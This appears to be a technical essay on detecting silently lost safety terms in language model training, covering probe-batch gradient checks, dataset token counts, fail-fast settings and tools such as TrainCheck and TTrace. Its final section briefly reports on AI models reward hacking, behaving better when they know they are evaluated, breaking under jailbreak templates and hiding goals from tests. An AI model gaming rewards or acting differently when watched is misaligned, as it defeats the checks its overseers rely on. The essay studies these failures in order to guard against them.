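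Existing mutation tools for machine learning only partly cover safety terms. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) explains that DeepCrime has 24 kinds of mutation, based on 793 real faults, and changes the training code before the run starts. The mutations listed in *MuFF* (2025) include removing weight regularisation, which is the closest to deleting a safety penalty. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a mutation applies only if the training script contains the part it targets. A general tool has no mutation for a penalty that one team invented, so the team has to write its own mutants, most of which need only a one-line change.

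Reward rules and datasets need mutants as well. For a rule about reasoning, the mutant sends the reasoning to the grader along with the answer, and the swap test must fail. For a safety dataset, the mutant removes the dataset from the list that the loader reads, and the token-count test must fail. If either mutant passes every test, the test suite would not detect the loss of that safety term.

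## Checks during a run and when to stop it

A test suite checks one version of the program before training starts, usually on a small model and a few processors. The program rarely stays the same throughout a long run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers deliberately restarted the company's language model training 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. One job on 1,000 processors went through 28 runs in ten days.

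### What changes after launch

The data mix changes between stages of training. At ByteDance, a model first trains on general text. Later stages give more weight to mathematics and code, and then bring in longer documents. Each time the mix changes, a penalty that averages over the whole batch changes strength, and whoever writes the new list of datasets can leave out a safety dataset.

Restarts can also break a schedule. Suppose a coefficient should rise linearly to its full value over 1,000 steps, but the program resets its step count to zero at every restart. If the run restarts every 800 steps, the coefficient never gets above 80% of its full value and averages 40%. A test that ran the first 1,000 steps without a restart would miss this bug.

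ByteDance's system holds less urgent code changes until the next hardware failure forces a restart, or for 24 hours by default. This saves time, but a change can take effect when no one is watching. If a restart fails, the system may return to an older version of the code, which could undo a repair to a safety term. The one-step tests therefore have to run again after every restart.

ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a few steps after a restart and repeat them to confirm that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. If a speed improvement had accidentally deleted a penalty, the first repeated loss would differ. If it had detached the penalty from the gradient computation, the first loss would match but later ones would differ, because the penalty would no longer affect the weight updates. The comparison doesn't work for changes meant to alter the loss, such as a new data mix.

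Some faults, such as copies of the same weights drifting apart, appear only when training uses several processors, so a test on one processor can't catch them. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 processors. DeepSpeed, a widely used library for distributed training, was supposed to clip the gradient (shrink it when it is unusually large). For layers that several processors each held in full, it did so only on the first processor. The copies drifted apart for ten days while the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed only because they were investigating another error, and merging the copies took nine more days.

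A separate DeepSpeed bug could have removed a penalty completely. Some programs compute the gradients of the task loss and the penalty in separate calls and rely on the library to add them. According to a description of the fix on SemanticDiff, a site that displays code changes, DeepSpeed kept only the last call's gradient when it stored optimiser data in ordinary memory to save space on the graphics processor. If the task loss came last, the penalty had no effect on training. A test without that memory setting would not have detected the bug.

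### A probe batch that breaks the rule

The remedy is to repeat the comparison with and without the term on the live model. The team prepares a probe batch, a fixed set of inputs that it keeps out of training and on which the term must be non-zero. Every 100 steps, for example, the program does the following:

1. It finishes the current update, clears the stored gradients and saves the state of the random number generators.
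2. It computes the gradient of the total loss on the probe batch, using the production code and the live coefficient.
3. It repeats the calculation with the coefficient at zero and subtracts. The difference is the term's own gradient.
4. It records the length of that gradient (the norm), its ratio to the length of the task gradient, and its direction.
5. It compares these readings with their bounds, clears the gradients, restores the random state and goes back to training without an optimiser step.

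For the penalty on revealing a private name, for example, the name has a probability of 0.25 at the violating fixture, the next word in the training text is the name, and λ is 2. The task gradient on the four logits has length 0.866 and the penalty gradient has length 0.433, so the ratio of penalty to task is 0.5. To check the direction, the program computes the gradient of the intended penalty with a separate, simple implementation and takes the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the measured penalty gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

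| State of the penalty | Length | Ratio to task gradient | Cosine with intended penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.433 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Detached, or coefficient misspelt | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Wrong sign | 0.433 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Coefficient stuck halfway through its warm-up | 0.217 | 0.25 | 1 |

Fixed bounds don't suit a coefficient that changes. If λ rises from 0 to 2 over 10,000 steps, the healthy ratio in this example is a quarter of λ. A fixed lower bound of 0.2 would raise false alarms until step 4,000, and a bound low enough to accept the early steps would never raise an alarm later. The program should divide the ratio by the scheduled coefficient first:

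```python
def term_ok(step, g, g_task, g_intended):
    lam = manifest.coefficient(step)     # what the team intended
    if lam == 0:
        return norm(g) < NOISE
    strength = norm(g) / norm(g_task) / lam
    return 0.15 < strength < 0.4 and cosine(g, g_intended) > 0.9
```

The intended coefficient has to come from a record that the training code doesn't use to set its own coefficient. Otherwise, a misspelt setting would make both values zero and the check would pass. The limits of 0.15 and 0.4 are illustrative. A team would set its own limits from a healthy pilot run, since both gradients change as a model learns.

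Successful training can make a working penalty look broken. Once the model gives the name a probability below 5%, the penalty and its gradient on the probe batch are zero, as they would be if the penalty had failed. The program can restore the violation by adding a constant to the name's logit during the probe only. If the model has learned to give the name 1% and the other three tokens 33% each, adding about 3.5 brings the name back to 25%. The constant doesn't block the gradient, which still has to pass through the whole network. The same method makes a KL penalty nonzero at the first step, when the policy and the reference are still identical.

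A probe batch should contain about as much ordinary text as a training batch does, because a batch of only violations would hide dilution by ordinary text.

Checking a reward component requires a stored group of completions instead. Suppose four completions all earn a task reward of 1 and one of them loses 0.1 for a violation. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the violating completion a weight of −0.075 and the others 0.025. With the component switched off, all four weights are zero. Checking the weights is usually enough, because the task reward reaches the parameters by the same route, so a break there would also stop the model from learning the task.

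The probe does not cover the optimiser. In the conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) give two conditions that a program can check during ordinary steps: that copies of the same weights on different processors agree, and that an optimiser step changes the parameters. Software can also infer such conditions from healthy runs.

### Counting what the model trains on

The probe batch bypasses the data loader, so a run can pass every probe without training on any safety examples. Continuing the pre-launch count of unmasked tokens from each dataset throughout the run reveals this problem. The totals should cover all processors and be saved in each checkpoint so that a restart doesn't reset them.

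The expected number of safety examples determines how long to wait before raising an alarm. If 2% of examples are safety examples and a batch holds 1,024, an average batch has about 20, and the chance of a batch with none is about one in a billion. A single batch with none is therefore a fault, provided the loader draws examples at random. If only 0.1% are safety examples, 36% of batches would have none in a correct run. But 100 batches should contain about 102 in total, give or take 10, so a total below 50 would be a clear sign of a fault.

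Each reward component needs a count of the completions it scored with a real number and a count of failed grader calls. Verma advises treating any reward of None as a fatal error during development. That is too strict for a mixed dataset in which each function applies only to some rows, but the team can state how many rows each function should score and stop the run if the actual count is far off. For an algorithm like GRPO, counting the groups in which the safety component varied also helps, because the component affects the model's updates only through those groups.

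The automated search of grader inputs can also run throughout training to check a rule that keeps the chain of thought out of the reward. If the rule is working, the search should find no matches.

### Where to measure, and the cost

The reading should come from the gradient the optimiser is about to use, after the program has added up all parts of the batch and averaged across processors, but before clipping. The training loop in the Kempner Institute's *Gradient utilities* shows the usual order, with clipping only after the last part of the batch. When building their TTrace tool, Jiang and colleagues had to add a call just before the optimiser step, because many distributed programs keep a 32-bit copy of the gradient that is accessible only at that point.

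PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad` returns a gradient without storing it, which leaves the training gradients unchanged, but PyTorch's documentation warns that the standard wrapper for splitting a batch across processors doesn't work with this function. A reply in the forum thread *DistributedDataParallel with autograd.grad* explains that the wrapper averages gradients when PyTorch stores them. Without the averaging, each processor would measure only its own share of the probe batch, and one whose share contained no violation would report a dead penalty. The ordinary `backward` call avoids this problem and also exposes faults in how gradients are accumulated, such as the DeepSpeed bug.

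For very large models, no processor holds the whole gradient. PyTorch can divide the parameters, gradients and optimiser data among processors and reassemble a full array on request. The program can compute the norm without reassembling the gradient. Each processor sums the squares of its own slice, and the program adds these sums and takes the square root, so slices with norms 3 and 4 give a total norm of 5. The program can also compute the cosine from sums over slices. If several processors hold a full copy of the same layer, the sums must include it only once.

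DeepSpeed has functions that read only the local slice of a gradient. It also computes the norm of the whole gradient by default, and its developers advise against turning this off if any part of the program uses that norm.

With 16 probe examples, the check adds about 0.03% to the computation, because its two gradient calculations process 32 examples every 100 steps while training processes 102,400. Small batches use the hardware less efficiently, but even if each calculation took as long as a full training step, the check would add 2% to the training time. The program also needs memory for a second gradient, but it can reduce this by comparing only a few layers.

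Testing the model's behaviour is much slower. Verma reports that one full validation of a search agent took about 68 minutes, compared with 50 seconds for a training step, and that validating too often can lengthen a run by 40 to 70%.

### Failing loudly

Many faults don't need a probe because the program can refuse to start. *Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) describes a program that reads its maximum number of connections from a settings file and uses 10 if the entry is missing. After a typo in the file, everything seems fine until customers notice slowdowns, which may take days to explain. If the program instead stops and names the missing entry and the file, the developer can fix the typo in 30 seconds. A misspelt KL coefficient that defaults to zero is the same mistake, but there are no customer complaints to reveal it.

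A loader for training settings can follow Shore's advice:

```python
def check_settings(s):
    problems = [f"unknown setting: {k}" for k in s if k not in KNOWN]
    for k in SAFETY_COEFFICIENTS:
        if k not in s:
            problems.append(f"{k} is missing and has no default")
        elif is_signed_off(s[k]):        # {"off": True, "reason": ...}
            continue
        elif not s[k] > 0:               # also catches "not a number"
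            problems.append(f"{k} is {s[k]}; to disable it, record why")
    if problems:
        raise SettingsError("\n".join(problems))
```

A safety coefficient has no default here, so a library upgrade can't change it unnoticed. The program rejects names it doesn't know, which catches misspellings such as `kl_coeff` for `kl_coef`. A team can still train without a KL penalty, as many do, but it has to record that choice and the reason for it, because a zero alone could be a mistake.

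The function collects every problem before it stops. *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (Shore, 2005) includes reader Dave Kipfer's objection that stopping at the first missing entry makes the user fix the file one failure at a time. Fixing it this way could waste a day on a cluster where each attempt waits in a queue.

The function also raises an exception instead of printing a warning, which would be easy to miss among the thousands of lines in a training log. An ordinary `if` followed by `raise` is more reliable for this than Python's `assert` statement, because Python removes every `assert` when run with the `-O` flag or the equivalent environment variable. Shore warns against disabling assertions in deployed software, since any error there has already got past the tests.

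But Shore doesn't want programs to crash over every error. In a system that processes a list of jobs, a central handler can record the failure, alert an administrator and go on to the next job. Training code could handle a grader timeout the same way, by discarding that group of completions and adding one to the failure counter. The earlier faulty example recorded a violation score of zero instead. Shore also advises removing code elsewhere that catches all exceptions, because that code keeps exceptions from reaching the central handler.

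### The run manifest

Verma attaches a run manifest, a file that records what produced the model, to every checkpoint. It lists the software versions, the random seeds, fingerprints of the data filter and the evaluation script, and the KL penalty's coefficient, estimator and placement (in the reward or the loss). The KL entries would let a reviewer recognise $k_1$ in the loss without reading any code.

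Verma learned the value of a complete record while working with a method for speeding up text generation. In this method, a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate fell from about 0.283 in one test to 0.0005 in a later test with the same models, and no error appeared. Nobody could establish the cause because the original launch options were not fully recoverable.

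It helps to keep two versions of the settings for safety terms. People write the intended version, which lists each coefficient's schedule, each dataset's expected share and any term that is deliberately off. The program writes the actual version from the values in memory after it has applied all its defaults. Comparing the two at every start catches settings that the program accepted but ignored. After a restart, comparing the actual version with the one from before the restart catches unintended changes.

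### The case for and against stopping

Deciding whether an alarm should stop a run is harder. If a check wrongly fails once in 10,000 times on a healthy run, running it 100,000 times will produce about ten false alarms on average, and the chance of having none is less than 0.01%.

Wan and colleagues describe one stalled job that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. If ten false alarms each idled 9,600 processors for that long, they would waste 144,000 processor-hours, or about 0.7% of a three-month run. That would add noticeably to the roughly 3% that ByteDance lost to all interruptions on a run of this size.

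Not stopping can waste far more time than the ten false alarms, which take 15 hours. If a penalty stops working 40% of the way through a run and the team finds out only at the end, it has to repeat 54 days of training or release a model that trained without the penalty for those days. In hardware time alone, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 1.2% per run. Repairs late in training may also be incomplete, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

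The better argument against stopping is that people learn to dismiss frequent false alarms. If one run in ten has a real fault, a team will see about a hundred false alarms for every true one. An alarm that everyone ignores is worse than none, because the team's managers will believe the penalty is being monitored. General-purpose detectors are especially prone to false alarms. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues applied standard anomaly detection to losses and accuracies, it raised many alarms throughout training however they tuned it.

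Checking every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the expected number of false alarms from ten to 0.1, but a dead penalty can then go unnoticed for up to 100 steps, or 0.1% of a 100,000-step run. Conditions that are exactly true or false, such as whether the coefficient matches the manifest, cause few false alarms and can be checked at every step.

Repeating a failed check also reduces false alarms, and a dead penalty will still fail both times. If a repeat confirms a false alarm 10% of the time, the ten false alarms become one. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million if false alarms were independent, but often they aren't, because a check whose bound is slightly too tight will fail again a second later for the same reason. The repeat should therefore use a different probe batch, and preferably different processors.

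### Pausing, and graded responses

ByteDance's system already matches its response to its confidence. It replaces a machine at once when a graphics processor disappears, but waits for a second alert within five minutes when a network connection drops, because connections often recover by themselves. A team could treat safety terms similarly:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Missing or unknown setting, or a coefficient that differs from the manifest | Refuse to start, or stop at once |
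| Term's gradient at zero while its coefficient is above zero | Save a checkpoint, pause, and repeat with another probe batch; stop if it fails again |
| No safety examples in a period that should contain many | Save a checkpoint, pause, and inspect the data loader |
| Gradient ratio outside its bounds | Repeat, alert a person and keep training; pause if it persists for several checks |
| Isolated grader failures | Discard the affected groups and count them; pause above an agreed rate |

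Verma recommends a monitor whose stopping rule would be wrong for a safety term, although it combines several signals. A drop in the randomness of the model's outputs can mean that training is collapsing or that the model is becoming good at its task, so the monitor stops the run only if rewards have also stopped varying and scores on held-out problems have stopped improving. A model that has lost its safety penalty may keep improving on those problems, in which case the monitor would let the run continue. A monitor for a safety term should instead combine other readings of the same term, such as a second probe and the counters.

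Pausing a run wastes less processor time than it used to. Wan and colleagues save a copy of the training state at every step, with an overhead below 0.9%. On 16,384 processors, restarting with changed code took 65 seconds when they kept the software environment in place and 768 seconds when they requeued the whole job. The faster restart used about 300 processor-hours instead of 3,500. Saving to slower network storage can take more than 20 minutes, according to Verma, so an emergency checkpoint should go to local disks first.

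The program should also keep the last checkpoint that passed every safety check. If all the checks passed at step 40,000 and one failed at step 40,100, the team can repair the code and repeat only those 100 steps. Without that record, the team would not know how far back to go. Automatic repairs need the same checks afterwards. ByteDance's system treats a return to older code as successful if training restarts, but training would also restart if the safety penalty were missing.

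Teams should choose the bounds and responses before the run, as Verma advises for the thresholds used to decide whether to release a model. Teams close to a deadline may be tempted to loosen a bound that the run keeps violating.

The alarm can also fail silently. To test it, the program can occasionally run the probe with the term deliberately switched off and confirm that the check fails and a person receives the alert. Safety engineers call this a proof test and have methods for deciding how often to do it.

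## How much existing tools catch

A team has to write most of the checks described so far for its own safety terms. Researchers have also built general tools that look for silent faults in any training code, and have published detection rates for several of them. None of the bugs used to measure those rates was a lost penalty, so the rates don't carry over directly to safety terms. Whether a tool would catch a fault in a safety term depends on what it compares the training code with.

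### Checks on a single batch

The earliest tools, TFCheck (2019), AUTOTRAINER (2021) and DeepDiagnosis (2022), monitored quantities such as gradients and the loss during a training run to detect problems like gradients that shrink almost to zero, as Gwardys recounts. A model that has lost a safety penalty usually has none of these problems.

Gwardys's own library, torchtest2, runs up to 18 checks before training, in about a second. The developer passes it a model and one batch of data, usually with a loss function and an optimiser. Some checks test whether every trainable parameter receives a gradient, belongs to the optimiser and changes after one step. Others change the input, for example by replacing one image in a batch, which should not affect the model's outputs for the other images.

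Gwardys tested the library on 17 kinds of injected bug, such as cutting the computation graph halfway through a network or leaving the last layer out of the optimiser. The first tests, on 103 models, also exposed faults in the library. After fixing them, Gwardys froze the code and ran it on 191 models from families not used in its development. An alarm counted as a detection only if the library had not already flagged the same model without the bug.

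| Tool | Injected bugs detected | Healthy models failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest, an older library | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Smoke test | About 0% | 0% |

The one-batch overfitting test trains repeatedly on the same few examples and requires the loss to fall. The smoke test only requires one training step to run and produce a finite loss. Gwardys wrote the training monitor to imitate AUTOTRAINER and DeepDiagnosis, which work with a different library, so the 48% does not measure how well the original tools perform.

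The 6% refers to 11 seemingly healthy models that failed the test, and three more failed when Gwardys repeated it with other random seeds. Of these 14 failures, eight were correct findings, five were false alarms, and one was caused by the reduced size of the test model. The correct findings included three language models that ignored the mask marking padding tokens. A failure is therefore worth investigating, even on a model that seems healthy.

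The library is less useful on real bugs. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found only three that the library could detect. That fraction understates the library's usefulness, because only nine of the problems were silent bugs. Another 13 raised an error anyway, and six were not bugs. In a second collection of 18 silent training errors, the library could detect three. Gwardys reproduced five of the six detectable bugs from the two collections, and the library flagged all five.

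Most of the other silent bugs were in the code around the model, such as data loading and distributed training. Many faults in safety terms also occur in that code. A check that receives only a model and one batch can't find a misspelt setting or a missing dataset.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

The second collection comes from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, who described the BLOOM failure and built a tool called TrainCheck to catch errors of that kind. They first studied 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and accounts of industrial training runs. About a third came from users' own code and another third from training frameworks, with most of the rest in mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. Frameworks also change too quickly for anyone to keep a handwritten set of checks up to date, so TrainCheck infers its rules from programs that work:

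1. It records the function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser during healthy runs, such as a library's official examples.
2. It uses these records to fill in templates, such as "A and B always have the same value" or "B happens during every call to A".
3. For each candidate rule, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
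4. It checks the remaining rules during a new run.

The third step was essential for catching the BLOOM bug, in which copies of the same weights drifted apart, breaking the rule that weights agree across processors. Even in a healthy run, that rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers were split between processors. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. From a run on only two processors, TrainCheck found that the rule holds for layers that several processors store in full. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug, the faulty code first ran in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the next one.

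TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one step of the fault. Detectors that looked for spikes, trends and anomalies in the usual metrics together caught two. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs in training libraries. Its false-positive rate stayed below 2% when it had five or six similar programs to learn from, and it typically slowed training by less than 2%.

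TrainCheck's 18 detections depended on suitable example programs. With five tutorial programs chosen at random from the relevant frameworks, it caught an average of 76% of those 18 errors. One error involved a mixture-of-experts model, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used such a model.

In one of the two misses, a program miscalculated its number of training steps and stopped early. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers because doing so would slow the program too much, so it didn't catch the error. It could miss a wrong coefficient on a safety penalty for the same reason, since the coefficient is usually an ordinary Python number.

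### Comparison with a reference

A developer who has a simpler version of a program can compare the program with it. TTrace, by Jiang, Fu and colleagues, runs the same training step on several processors and on one, with identical parameters and data, then compares the outputs and gradients of each part of the model.

Correct versions also differ slightly because of rounding. To estimate how much, TTrace runs the single-processor version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. Differences well above this estimate indicate a bug. In the examples Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the bugs caused errors around 100 times as large as the rounding error. One comparison took 54 seconds to find the bug that had taken more than six hours to show up in the loss curves.

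TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for distributed training, and its companion library. To use it, a developer has to describe how the program splits each part of the model. The models in these tests also had to fit on one processor.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that two programs agree on every input, which testing one step cannot do. It replaces the numbers with symbols and compares the resulting formulas. For example, if two processors each compute half of a sum, the tool must prove that the program adds the halves together for any input. If the program omits the addition, the proof fails and the tool produces a counterexample.

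A formula for a whole language model would be too long to check, so TrainVerify splits the model into stages. It also shrinks the matrices. A matrix operation applies the same formula to every entry, and Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the smaller matrices still holds at full size. Checking the training plan for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took eight hours, and checking the plan for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took nine. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs on a smaller model, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. TrainVerify's proofs do not cover rounding, memory management or the low-level code that carries out each operation.

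In reinforcement learning, the environment, which computes observations and rewards, often runs separately from the program that trains the policy, so each can be used to check the other. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted the data passing between them, for example by replacing some rewards with zero. A threshold on the learning curve caught at most one in ten faulty runs unless the fault affected every value. When they replaced every reward with zero, the logs for two tasks showed the best possible score, because all the real rewards in those tasks were zero or negative.

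They then recorded every step on both sides and compared the records. This caught the fault in all 585 runs where they tried it. It added a median of 3% to training time on the one task where they measured the overhead.

### What happens when somebody deletes a penalty

If somebody deletes the penalty on revealing a private name, the next-word loss still sends a gradient to every parameter, so torchtest2's gradient and optimiser checks pass. None of Gwardys's 17 injected bugs removes an added loss term. The closest bugs cut the graph in the middle of the network or disconnect the entire loss, and both stop at least part of the model from learning.

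The library's own overfitting check can flag the correct program and pass the broken one. By default, it warns unless the loss falls to 10% of its starting value. In the one-parameter model, the correct program's loss starts at 5 and can't fall below 4.5, so it triggers the warning. Without the penalty, the loss falls from 4 to 0 and the check passes.

Penalties with their own parameters, such as an extra layer that predicts violations, are an exception. If the penalty disappears, that layer receives no gradient and torchtest2 fails the model. torchtest2 would also catch the fault described earlier, in which a programmer added a safety layer after creating the optimiser.

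TrainCheck can only learn about a penalty that is in its example runs. Official examples won't contain a penalty that a team invented, and an earlier run of the team's own program may already be missing it. In either case, TrainCheck has no rule that would detect the deletion. If the examples do include a working penalty in its own function, TrainCheck could learn that every training step calls that function. It would then catch a deletion, but not a coefficient of zero, because the program would still call the function. It would also miss a wrong sign because, to save space, it stores only a hash of each array, which changes when the weights change but doesn't show in which direction.

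TTrace and TrainVerify have a similar limitation. In TrainVerify, Lu and colleagues assume that the single-processor model is what the developers want, and they generate it from the same code as the distributed plan. A penalty deleted from that code is missing from both versions, so the proof still succeeds. These tools can catch a penalty that is applied when training uses one processor but lost when it uses many. In principle, a comparison like TTrace's would reveal the DeepSpeed bug that kept only the last of several gradients, although TTrace doesn't yet support DeepSpeed.

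Even then, TTrace can detect a missing penalty only if the penalty measurably affects the step being compared. A correct KL penalty has no gradient at the first step if the reference model is a copy of the policy, so removing it would not change the gradient at that step. Rounding in bf16 can change a number by up to about 0.4%, so a penalty that supplied only 0.1% of the gradient could also go missing without exceeding the tolerance.

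An independent reference does not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues require every reference in Plumbline, Amazon's checker, to come from somewhere other than the code under test. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also injects that fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the injected fault. But Plumbline treats a loss as correct only if it equals the average next-token loss. On the violating fixture for the name penalty, that average is about 1.39, and the penalty raises the total to 1.79. Plumbline would therefore reject the program with a working penalty and accept the one without it.

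The two records in Gou and Lu's method would also match if the environment's reward code left out a safety component, because the trainer would receive exactly the reward that the environment sent. Gou and Lu acknowledge that their method can't detect errors inside the environment.

Even a much better general tool could still have this problem, because a program that lost its penalty by accident can be identical to one whose developers never wanted a penalty. The same ambiguity can cause false alarms. In one case, 26 of TrainCheck's 100 alarms were about missing calls to a function that the example program used and the new program correctly did not. A team that deliberately removed a penalty would get the same kind of alarm, so somebody has to tell the tool which terms the program is supposed to have.

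### Declaring the term

One of Gwardys's injected bugs shows how much a declaration can help. Developers can give torchtest2 a list of the layers that should stay frozen, and this bug trained a layer on that list. On the unseen models, torchtest2 detected the bug in 94% of cases, while the other four tools detected essentially none, because training an additional layer is a fault only if the developer wanted it frozen. One of the real bugs that the library could detect was also of this kind, and only a developer who had listed the frozen layers could have found it.

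A declaration for a safety term needs slightly more information:

```python
SAFETY_TERMS = {
    "name_penalty": {
        "quantity": excess_name_probability,  # training should lower this
        "coefficient": lambda step: 2.0,      # intended value at each step
        "fixture": VIOLATING,                 # must make the term non-zero
    },
}
```

With the quantity, a tool can recognise a reversed sign, and with the coefficient it can tell a deliberate zero from a fault. This information could go in the run manifest. None of the tools reads such a file, but a developer can give each of them the part it needs:

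| Tool | What the developer has to supply | Faults it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | The weighted penalty from the real program as the entire loss, and a violating fixture as the batch | Wrong sign, or a coefficient that is too small |
| TrainCheck | A separate function for the penalty, and example runs in which tests have shown that it works | Zero coefficient or wrong sign |
| TTrace | A single-processor version with a tested penalty, and a batch that breaks the rule | A contribution smaller than the rounding error |
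| TrainVerify | A single-processor version with a tested penalty | Rounding and memory faults |
| Plumbline | The penalty's formula and coefficient, as part of the rule for a correct loss | A detached penalty, unless the reference gradient also includes the term |

Making the penalty the entire loss is a small change that makes torchtest2 much more effective, because no task gradient can then hide a missing penalty. A detached penalty fails the check that the loss is connected to the model. A zero coefficient gives every parameter a zero gradient, which produces a warning. Developers should treat that warning as a failure, because the fixture guarantees that the correct gradient is not zero.

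TTrace and TrainVerify are most useful when combined with a team's own tests. Tests on one processor can establish that the penalty has the right value and gradient, but they don't cover the distributed program. TTrace or TrainVerify can then check that the distributed program performs the same calculation.

Some declarations are a single line. In the masking bug that Verma describes, the mask can exclude every token, and an assertion that it selects at least one token stops the run. This works because no developer wants to train on zero tokens, but it would not catch a mask that excluded only the safety examples. Detecting that requires the separate token count for each safety dataset.

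Declaring every term takes work, and the declaration can contain mistakes. If a model stored the same weights under two names and the developer used the second one in the list of frozen layers, an early version of torchtest2 ignored that entry. The developer would have believed the library was checking those weights. Gwardys changed it to recognise both names and to warn about any name that matches nothing in the model. For a safety term, a name that matches nothing should stop the run, because the most likely explanations are a spelling mistake and a missing term.

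## Whether evaluating the trained model is enough

A team could object that all this declaring and testing is unnecessary. It will evaluate the model's behaviour before release anyway, and if losing a safety term makes the model less safe, the evaluation should reveal it. If the evaluation reveals nothing, the term apparently didn't matter. For this argument to work, all of the following have to be true:

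1. Losing the term changes the model's behaviour by a measurable amount.
2. The evaluation includes situations in which the behaviour changes.
3. The change is larger than the noise in the results.
4. The team can trace a bad result to the missing term.
5. The team finds out early enough to repair the model.

If each of these held for 80% of dropped terms, independently of the others, evaluation would lead to a timely repair only about 33% of the time.

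### Whether losing the term changes anything

Some training terms make no visible difference to the behaviour they target, even when they work correctly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against a judge it could fool, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge, which was not used in training, found similar reward hacking at every value. This evaluation would therefore not have revealed a bug that set the coefficient to zero.

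If the evaluation measured everything the team wanted from such a penalty, a defender of the argument can fairly reply that the penalty isn't worth protecting. But a team may also want the KL penalty to preserve the model's earlier safety training, which this experiment did not measure. Safety terms can also overlap. If a dataset and a penalty each prevent the same violation, losing one won't cause the violation until the other fails too.

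### Whether the evaluation covers it

An evaluation can only detect a change in the situations it includes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so prompts from actual attackers may be closer to the benchmarks. Still, a team that finds no violations on one set of prompts can't put a limit on violations on another set without a reason to think the two are alike. For instance, tests without harmful system prompts could have missed the effect of Claude Opus 4's missing dataset.

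Attacks that worked on an earlier model are an imperfect guide to a new one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. They then tried 91 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Among pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the best template for one model was also the best for the other only 27% of the time. Old attacks are still worth keeping, because the prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on the other.

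Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Golechha, Black and Bloom added different sentences to the prompt of a model that had learned to reward hack (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misaligned answers more than telling it to act ethically. The researchers tested only two models on small samples and are not confident in the effect.

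Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model would not expose a model that hid its goals, chose carefully when to act on them and reasoned in ways nobody could interpret. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to examine intermediate checkpoints, datasets and reward signals too.

### Sample size and noise

Suppose the penalty on revealing a private name halves the violation rate, from 2% of test conversations to 1%. A team compares its new model, which has lost the penalty, with an earlier one in which it worked. The number of trials it needs for each model is approximately

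$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two violation rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0099)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

With 500 trials per model, the power is only about 25%. Smaller rates need more trials, and Kaur calculates that a team needs about 4,670 prompts per model to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, which give a power of about 23% and 19% respectively. Large effects are much easier to detect, and fewer than 50 trials per model can distinguish 20% from 2%.

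The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template. If each family has 10 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction multiplies the required number of trials by 1.9, to about 4,400. Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a library for comparing evaluations, the correct standard error can then be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Reducing it to that value would take more than nine times as many trials. Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because a difficult prompt then affects both.

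Tests of agents add their own noise, because each attempt involves many random choices. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement with 80% power takes nine complete evaluation runs per agent.

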